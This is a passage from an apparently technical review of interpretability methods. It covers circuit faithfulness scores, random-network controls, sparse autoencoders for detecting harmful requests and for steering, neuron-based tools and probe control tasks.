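For example, circuit A may describe the model better than circuit B but, unlike B, depend on a steady signal from a head outside the circuit. If a researcher sets that head's output to 0, A breaks down and B gets the higher score. The score therefore reflects how well each circuit copes with the ablation as well as how well it describes the model.

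Miller and colleagues compared published tests in 2024 and listed six choices that every test involves, some of which look harmless. For instance, a researcher can run the model on the normal prompt and replace everything outside the circuit with signals from an altered prompt, or run it on the altered prompt and restore the normal signals inside the circuit. Both methods test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. But in the second, the restored signals can also travel through connections outside the circuit, so a circuit with a missing connection may still pass. Miller and colleagues concluded that published scores partly reflect the researchers' choices. Geng and colleagues add that such choices can change which of two circuits scores higher.

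To test their explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the search methods' results. Each pair differed in agreement by at least half a point and was misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, left the circuits unchanged, and recomputed the scores. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that made the better circuit score higher on both sets of prompts. These included 49 of the 50 pairs misranked with resampling, so even signals from real prompts can distort the context. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

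This is good evidence that context distortion contributes to these misrankings. But the figure of 96 is less impressive than it sounds, because Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair and needed only one to work. A restored signal may also give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, so they offer the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a better faithfulness score.

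A more basic limit of the study is that agreement with the intact model is itself measured under ablation, so context distortion can affect it too. A circuit can also give the same answers as the model without using the same mechanism. Even circuits from careful research are doubtful reference points, since the published circuit for Python documentation agrees with its model on only 34% of the held-out answers. Geng and colleagues compared two measures of how well a circuit imitates a model, not how well it works on a safety task, so their results don't show whether a more faithful circuit is any better for detecting harmful requests or finding hidden goals.

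### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Interchange interventions test an explanation more specifically, but they rely on an *alignment map*, a rule that translates between activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search uses only maps that rotate the activation space, while the theory of causal abstraction allows far more complicated ones.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers can match any network to any algorithm for the task if there is no limit on the map between them. The proof's main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that each possible output can result from some activation at each layer, and that the network solves the task.

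The sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" shows how this can happen. One simple algorithm for completing it stores whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, then uses that to choose the answer. If the activation contains the whole sentence in some form, a complex enough map can compute the pattern from the names and store it in a single number. When the researcher overwrites that number, the map can look up an activation that makes the network output the other name. The intervention succeeds even if the network never computed the pattern.

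This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave almost perfect accuracy from the start. Rotations alone came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had finished training.

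They found a similar pattern in a small network that receives four items and reports whether the first pair and the last pair both match or both differ. With rotations, the variables for the two comparisons were easy to find in the early layers and much harder in the third. With flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. So a claim that a network stores a variable in one layer and not in another may depend on which map is used.

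The theorem is less damaging than it first appears, because it shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited examples or that it will work on new inputs. For the small network, an algorithm that merely copies the first item stayed at about 50% accuracy with every map Sutter and colleagues tried, though they suspect a larger map would have worked.

A high score with a rotation is therefore still evidence, but only if the model stores the variable along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models don't always do this. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss what the model stores in other forms, but allowing any map may lead them to find what isn't there. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and it applies to the more flexible extensions of DAS in the 2025 competition. It would help to report how complicated a map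 has to be before it works, since simpler maps were enough later in training.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested very many locations without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

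*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a worse version of the same problem. It collects cases in which researchers got plausible explanations from networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to explain. The methods include probes, SAEs, circuit searches and causal abstraction.

Their remedy is to run the same method on networks that lack the supposed mechanism and see whether the real network does better. If *B* is the number of random networks, the probability of getting such a high score by chance is estimated as

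p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the real one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks can be enough for the test, because the smallest possible *p* is then 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing. But when they compared BERT with 100 copies whose weights they had randomised, they couldn't statistically distinguish any layer from the random copies. When they tested probes for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were distinguishable. They explain that much of this information is already in the words themselves, and that random layers preserve it. The probes are accurate, but their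 accuracy is poor evidence that BERT learned to compute what they predict.

The same test would detect the flexible maps. If random networks reach 100%, a trained network that also reaches 100% has a *p*-value of 1.

Besides comparing a model with a network that has random weights, researchers can randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a version of the model from early in training. Each comparison rules out a different alternative. Méloux and colleagues describe beating a random network as a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all pass. They illustrate this with a very small model that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1.

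| Proposed circuit | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 | Output for input 0 if A is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The model itself | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuits "A only", "B only" and "A and B" all get perfect faithfulness scores when we ablate everything outside the circuit. Minimality makes matters worse because it rules out "A and B", the only complete description. Forcing A to 1 shows that "B only" is wrong, and forcing B to 1 does the same for "A only". Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also reveal the problem, since the model still works after ablating either unit alone.

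Large networks often have backups of this kind, so a search may find one sufficient route and miss another. In the small example, the interventions that would distinguish the candidates are obvious. Méloux and colleagues say that finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem, and that until it is solved, researchers should report all the explanations that fit the evidence instead of picking one.

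### Agreement with human experts

Another way to check an explanation is to compare it with one that experts have published. This has become more attractive now that AI agents can produce explanations faster than people can check them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of circuits from six published analyses. The agent ran experiments on each component, using about 14 tool calls on average, and described what the component does. It then grouped components with similar functions. A second model, GPT-5, judged whether the descriptions matched those of the human researchers.

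The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanations in one go. Haklay and colleagues think the agent's ability to test its own hypotheses is a real advantage. A score based only on the final answer doesn't measure this ability.

Haklay and colleagues also found mistakes in the answer key. An earlier study had called one attention head in a Pythia model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the piece of text just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the experts.

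An agent can also do well by remembering the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for indirect object identification, it recited individual heads and their roles without running any experiments. To test whether the agent relied on this knowledge, they mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that the agent used the experiments to some extent, but it could have tolerated that much noise either by relying on memory or by detecting the pattern despite the noise.

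As an alternative, they propose a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. A good grouping therefore puts two heads together if and only if they are interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average was between −0.13 and 0.07, although its best runs beat the experts on three tasks.

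This test depends on what the model does, so it is closer to faithfulness than agreement with experts is. But it only checks how the heads are grouped, so an agent could group them perfectly and still describe every group incorrectly. Even the experts' scores are not very high, which again suggests that published circuits are a weak standard of truth.

### Faithful in what sense?

Even with a perfect test procedure, researchers would still have to decide what an explanation claims. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a made-up model that has four input features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three explanations that each assign an importance to every feature.

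| Importance of features 1–4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

*Infidelity* here is the explanation's average squared error in predicting the effect of removing each feature alone. The explanation in the top row predicts every effect exactly. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the model's score when only the explanation's two most important features remain, and *comprehensiveness* is the drop when those two are removed. The top explanation comes last on both measures because the features interact. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by only 2 points, and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19.

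Each explanation scores best on one measure. The measures are all valid, but they test different claims: that the numbers predict individual effects, that the chosen features are enough, or that the model depends on those features. When an explanation is a list of numbers, readers can't tell from the list which claim is meant, so Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's intended use has to determine the claim.

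Their example is US lenders, who must give the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. The official guidance requires the reasons to be accurate but allows several ways of choosing them. A lender may, for example, name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for people who only just passed. The two methods could produce different factors. A lender has grounds for preferring one method to another because of the notice's purposes, which include discouraging discrimination and helping people improve their applications.

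Claims about circuits can be ambiguous in a similar way. In the model with units A and B, either unit is enough on its own, so neither is necessary. It would therefore be misleading to call "A only" the mechanism just because it has perfect faithfulness.

### Better tests or a different criterion?

Some researchers have drawn drastic conclusions from problems like these. Shanklin and colleagues quote one group that studied graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects, and doubted whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for them.

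Defenders of faithfulness reply that these failures are a reason to improve the tests. Researchers discovered most of the failures by making faithfulness tests stricter, for example by comparing several ablations, using models with a known mechanism, or running the same method on random networks. Méloux and colleagues add that which explanation does best is an objective question once researchers have decided which interventions an explanation should predict, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. Explanations will sometimes tie, and researchers should then report the tie or run more interventions.

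They also point out that abandoning faithfulness wouldn't remove the need for controls, because a practical benchmark can produce dead salmons too. This is a strong point when someone uses success on a task as evidence about how a model works, but it matters less if they only care about the task. If a probe on a random network caught harmful requests as well as a probe on a trained one, the filter would still work, and the team would mainly want to know whether a cheaper filter could match it.

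The better tests also have limits. Checking several scores is sensible, but Geng and colleagues found 1,354 comparisons among circuits from ordinary language models, about 8% of those they made, in which the worse circuit scored higher on all three of their faithfulness formulas. The loss reached five percentage points in only 144 of these. Geng and colleagues also say nobody yet knows how to isolate a circuit without distorting its context.

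Faithfulness scores may be much less reliable on the models people want to understand than on test models with a known mechanism. Geng and colleagues found that scores computed with resampling misranked 8.7% of the pairs that search methods found in InterpBench's test models, and 18.0% of the pairs from ordinary language models. The comparison is rough because the tasks and circuits also differ.

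## Do sparse autoencoders with better fidelity scores work better in practice?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that reconstruct activations more accurately aren't reliably more useful, although few experiments have tested this directly. A direct test would score many SAEs on both fidelity and a practical task, then check whether the two rankings agree. Most of the well-known negative results instead compare SAEs with simpler tools, and the largest study of SAEs for steering compares their usefulness with their readability.

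Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer of a language model usually made the model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality, but guessed that SAEs could be useful tools despite their flaws. Researchers have since tested that guess on several kinds of task.

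### Lower fidelity, better-separated concepts

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench* to find out whether SAEs that improve on the usual scores also improve on other measures of quality. They tested more than 200 SAEs of several designs. The Matryoshka design did slightly worse than others on fidelity but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary size.

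Matryoshka SAEs are named after Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct each activation using its whole dictionary, while a Matryoshka SAE is also trained to do so using a series of smaller parts of the dictionary, each contained in the next. This makes the final reconstruction slightly less accurate, but it helps with a problem called *feature absorption*.

Suppose an SAE has one feature for animals and another for dogs. A sentence about a dog should activate both. But the SAE can activate fewer features if the dog feature also encodes that a dog is an animal and the animal feature stays off. The reconstruction is just as accurate and the sparsity score improves, but the animal feature now has an exception for dogs that is missing from its label. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest part of the dictionary may have an animal feature but no dog feature, so the animal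 feature has to activate for dogs too.

An exception like this could matter a lot if a safety team used a single feature to flag dangerous requests. Ranking the designs by fidelity would put the Matryoshka SAE behind SAEs with more of these exceptions. But separating concepts is not a safety task, so *SAEBench* leaves open whether better-separated features also make better detectors.

### Harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks

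A detector can score well for the wrong reasons. If only the harmless requests in its training data include questions, it can learn to treat a question mark as a sign that a request is harmless. It will pass a test on more requests from the same sources, then fail when somebody phrases a harmful request as a question. Researchers check for this with *shifted* or *out-of-distribution* data, which differs from the training data in ways that shouldn't change the right answer.

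In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this kind, which they had expected SAEs to do well on. If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe restricted to a few of them should detect "danger" or "violence" and have little capacity to fit accidental patterns. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation, so it can combine thousands of small clues, including misleading ones.

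The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. It also included jailbreaks, which are text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A jailbroken request still counted as harmful even if the model complied, because the aim was to detect what the user wanted, not whether the model refused. To make the task harder, the data also included harmless tasks that contained harmful text, such as asking the model how many words the text had.

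The 3,850 shifted examples came from different collections than the 4,046 training examples. They used two jailbreaks that were absent from the training data and included new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The probes took activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B as input.

The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training data and new data from the same sources, and 0.999 on the shifted data. (An AUROC of 1 means that every harmful request got a higher score than every harmless one.) The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on shifted data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. They then trained the SAEs further on chat conversations, in case the original training text had been unsuitable, but this closed only about half of the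 gap.

One of their experiments comes closer to testing fidelity. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations and compared it with one trained on the original activations, so any difference reflects what the SAE failed to preserve. The table shows how much the probe's score fell.

| SAE | Training data | New data, same sources | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
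| Trained further on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For both SAEs, the loss is negligible on familiar data but more than fifteen times as large on shifted data, so the average loss on ordinary text can be a poor predictor of the loss on unusual requests. The original SAE looks slightly better in the first two columns and worse in the third. These differences are small enough to be noise, but a team that chose between the SAEs on familiar data would have picked the one that lost more on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

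Smith and colleagues aren't sure why their prediction failed. The SAE may lack directions that matter for detecting harm. It may also have good features for accidental patterns, so limiting the probe to a few features wouldn't protect against them. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would do worse than a linear probe. They came to doubt their original reasoning and said they no longer knew what an ideal SAE should achieve here.

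The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for now. It based that decision on this experiment and on similar results other groups had found in probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models.

### More than a hundred datasets

A single failure might just mean that detecting harmful intent is a bad task for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore ran probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a chatbot wrote a passage.

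They measured something close to uplift. For each task, they imagined a researcher who tries five standard methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the researcher's options and checked whether the final test score went up. This is fairer than trying hundreds of SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score, because a real researcher has to choose a method before seeing the test results.

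With plenty of clean data, a researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues hadn't expected SAEs to help much with such data, so they also tested them under four difficult conditions.

| Difficulty | What they changed | Result with SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | As few as 2 training examples, up to 1,024 | No average improvement |
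| Unbalanced classes | Between 5% and 95% of examples in one class | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | No average improvement |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered prompts | Often worse than an ordinary linear probe |

The last two rows compare an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, because validation results predict test results poorly when labels are wrong or the data has shifted.

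One of the shifted tasks shows how a feature with a sensible label can fail. The task was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". This feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase, so its label was accurate for the English text but too broad.

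These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers*, which found that SAE features were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. Anthropic asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the dataset was one of the few that suit SAEs, or that the comparison was too easy.

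They illustrate the second possibility with their own data. SAE probes that read only the last position in the text beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines also got access to the whole prompt, through an ordinary probe that learns which positions to read. Much of the apparent benefit had come from reading the whole prompt, which doesn't require an SAE.

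Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs made slightly better probes on average, but the trend wasn't statistically significant, and the improvement was much smaller than the differences between SAEs. More than a year of work on better designs had improved fidelity, and the Matryoshka SAE had cleaner features, but neither had clearly made SAEs better for probing.

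Fidelity can still matter, though. Among SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, those with more features active at once made better probes, and such SAEs also tend to reconstruct activations more accurately. Dictionary size hardly mattered, even though larger dictionaries usually improve reconstruction too. Whether extra fidelity helps may therefore depend on how developers achieve it. Allowing more active features also makes each activation harder for a person to read.

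### How well SAEs steer

Steering tests measure control instead of detection. For example, a researcher might want a chatbot to bring up cake while it gives advice about job interviews. A good score has to penalise steering so weak that the chatbot never mentions cake, as well as steering so strong that the advice turns into nonsense about cake.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, had a second language model judge each answer. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*C*), for following the instruction (*I*) and for fluency (*F*). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

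steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores, so an answer with 2, 1 and 2 points gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any scale makes the overall score zero. For example, if the concept is cake, fluent interview advice that never mentions cake scores zero. The evaluator tries several steering strengths on some of the instructions, then uses the best one on the rest.

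When Wu and colleagues compared ways to steer a model, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs weren't competitive with either. SAEs also did worse than *difference-in-means*, the averaging method that researchers use to find a refusal direction. That method was also among the best at detecting concepts. Prompting is a demanding baseline, since a team that wants a chatbot to mention cake can usually ask it to, but it is also what people would use in practice.

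Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied later in 2025 with *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. But increasing a feature that activates on text about cake won't necessarily make a model write about cake. Arad and colleagues proposed selecting features by an *output score*, which measures their effect on what the model writes.

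In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this selection rule and one of their own on three models. Their own rule favours features that, when increased, cause the largest changes in the model's confidence in its most likely next words, in either direction. The table gives average steering scores out of a maximum of 2.

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
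|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by output score raised the averages by 71% to 80%, so the earlier results were partly due to poorly chosen features. Wang, Hu and colleagues say their rule improves on the output score by 52.5% on average, but the averages in the table imply 13% to 41%. They tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which probably inflates the result.

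The scores are also still low. The table compares SAEs only with other SAEs, so it doesn't show that good selection lets them match prompting. Each feature in this test has its own concept, so dropping a weak feature means dropping its concept too. A team that wants to steer along a concept such as honesty may find that the rule rejects the SAE's only feature for it.

### Do readable features steer better?

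The main aim of Wang, Hu and colleagues was to find out whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs, six levels of sparsity and the three models in the table. They then compared two rankings of the SAEs using *Kendall's rank correlation*, which is based on how often two rankings put a pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

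A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and unrelated rankings give a value around 0. Here is a made-up example with four SAEs.

| SAE | Rank for interpretability | Rank for steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 |

The rankings agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on the other two (A and B, C and D), so τ = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33.

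The real result was 0.298, close to this example, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs. With about 50 active features per activation, the correlation was 0.54. It was −0.22 with 520 and −0.05 with 820, though neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. When Wang, Hu and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Sparsity may therefore explain some of the overall relationship, since sparser SAEs tend to be both easier to read and better at steering.

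The interpretability score in this study measures readability, not faithfulness. A language model reads some texts that activate a feature, writes a description of the feature, and uses that description to predict which other texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. A feature can score perfectly even if the model never uses it to produce an answer. The score also doesn't measure fidelity, which is how well the SAE reconstructs activations. The weak correlation is a good reason not to choose SAEs for steering by readability, but it isn't evidence that faithful explanations are unhelpful.

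The study claims that the correlation disappears once researchers select the most effective features. It bases this on a correlation of −0.069 (confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07) between interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering score. But percentage improvement doesn't measure how well an SAE steers after selection. If one SAE improves from 0.20 to 0.40 and another from 0.10 to 0.20, both gain 100%, but the first still scores twice as high. The result shows that more interpretable SAEs don't improve by a larger percentage, but they could still steer better after selection.

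A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives more direct evidence that features with similar descriptions can have different effects. It collects ten groups of three to five features whose descriptions look alike, but only one feature in each group changes the model's answer to a given prompt. For a prompt asking the colour of a sapphire, for example, three features all look as if they could represent blue. The researchers chose the groups to illustrate the problem, so the post doesn't show how common the problem is.

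Average readability can also be misleading. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most of an SAE's features each respond to one particular pair of words, and the few others copy the activation without simplifying it. If there were 96,000 features of the first kind and 4,000 of the second, the reconstruction would be perfect and 96% of the features would have clear descriptions, but the unreadable 4% would account for nearly all of the reconstruction. A sparsity score would expose this SAE because so many features would be active at once. Less extreme versions are harder to detect, so Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

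Smith and colleagues tried to remove these frequent, hard-to-read features by adding a penalty during training. At the same sparsity, the new SAEs had slightly higher reconstruction error than those trained without the penalty, but they tended to be more readable under the weighted score. Smith and colleagues did not test them on steering or probing, and they acknowledge that the frequent features might represent something real that nobody has learned to interpret. If so, the penalty would make the SAE easier to read but a less accurate description of the model.

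### Using the model's own neurons

Researchers adopted SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but recent work has made neurons look more promising. Neurons need no extra training, and because they are part of the model, they introduce no reconstruction error.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons as both detectors and steering vectors. A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by how active the neuron is, to the model's activation, so researchers can steer with the same vector. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automatically written descriptions of it, and its contribution to the output.

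The neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could therefore be useful detectors for a team that has no labelled data to train a classifier. Avoiding reconstruction error isn't enough to make a tool competitive with trained classifiers, because a handful of neurons can still miss much of the information a classifier uses. In steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

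Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), explains why neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers assumed. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" in response to two prompts that look unrelated, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

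In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tested descriptions of neurons in a much larger Qwen model. Using the descriptions, a language model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a readability test like the one for SAEs. But they also used the descriptions to simulate each neuron's activation when it fires strongly. The simulated values undid 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. That is closer to a test of faithfulness, because the model has to run on activations predicted from the descriptions.

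### What the negative results count against

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to Smith and colleagues' report. He argued that sparse probing doesn't test whether SAEs break activations down into clear and complete concepts, since even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That might have been true, but it isn't specific to SAEs, and he saw no strong reason to expect it.

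Marks counts a linear probe as an ordinary classifier if nobody examines the direction it finds. So when such a probe beats an SAE, it may mean that interpretability as a whole is less necessary for that task, not just that SAEs are the wrong kind.

Nanda, one of the researchers behind the DeepMind report, replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so performing worse than a simple probe still counts against SAEs if the case for them is practical. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

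A reader who commented on Smith and colleagues' report pointed out that the model's notion of harm might overlap heavily with the benchmark's without being identical. An SAE that captured the model's notion would describe the model better but do worse at detecting what the benchmark counts as harmful. The reader suggested asking tools to predict what the model will do, for example whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. It would be harder to excuse an SAE for losing to a linear probe on that task.

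Marks would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar test on three of their shifted tasks, with a language model instead of people. The model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and the researchers tried keeping only the highest-ranked ones. Cutting the probe from eight features to one raised its AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, while the third seemed to need all eight. The improvements were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift in the data, and three tasks are too few to settle the question, but this use of SAEs does depend on being able to interpret their features.

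### Finding things nobody was looking for

SAEs train without labels, so they may be better suited than probes, which can only find what their labels describe, to discovering things researchers didn't know to look for. For example, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions and the HarmBench requests were all instructions. They corrected this and some other formatting differences before running the final comparison.

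The correction, which came from the tool that the linear probe outperformed, also contributed to the probe's near-perfect results. Without it, the probe might have learned the same patterns and done worse on shifted data.

Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. An SAE feature that seemed to recognise ungrammatical sentences often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, many of which turned out to be doubtful. When three large language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label in 25% of cases. In another dataset, a feature that mostly responded to punctuation could often distinguish AI-written text from human text, because the AI-written passages were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

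In both cases, an ordinary linear probe could have led to the same discovery. One probe's disagreements with the grammar labels also pointed to mislabelled sentences, and the other probe was most active on punctuation when the researchers ran it over a large collection of ordinary text. SAEs still have some practical advantages. Public databases already describe many SAE features, and an SAE can point to several separate patterns at once, while a probe combines everything into one score.

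Nanda thinks that most of the impressive uses of SAEs so far are in discovery and suggesting hypotheses, though he is unsure whether that should be the field's main focus. Marks accepts a comparison between SAEs and clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without being told what to look for. Clustering can give researchers a useful first impression, but the groups often have odd boundaries, and once someone has a definite hypothesis, a method trained to test it will probably do better. Many people once hoped SAEs would do much more, by providing a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has also moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards nearer-term safety work.

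Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems. He is more hopeful about cases where researchers know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. In one of his experiments, a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. The researchers read the descriptions of the SAE features involved and switched off those related to gender. This reduced the classifier's dependence on gender without any examples labelled for it. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the technique will work on harder ones. He claims only that interpretability could in principle solve problems of this kind, and that almost no other method has a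 chance of doing so.

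## Can a tool detect, steer or edit well without describing the mechanism?

A tool can detect, steer or edit well without describing the mechanism. A probe can catch dangerous requests even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Researchers can edit a fact by changing layers that don't seem to store it, and steering can work through a pathway that is normally inactive. Each success is still evidence about the model, but usually about something narrower than its mechanism.

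### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe may be accurate because it has learned the task itself, not because the model represents the answer. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to sort words into 45 grammatical categories such as singular noun. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Because these categories are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its category. *Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

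| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are equally good at grammar, but the large network is also good at memorising, so the network's accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer scores higher. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

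Control tasks rest on the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this because its method looked like the least selective probe on a control task, while its other experiments suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers raises a similar doubt. They suggest that words are easier to identify from ELMo's first layer, which would make random labels easier for the same probe to learn there.

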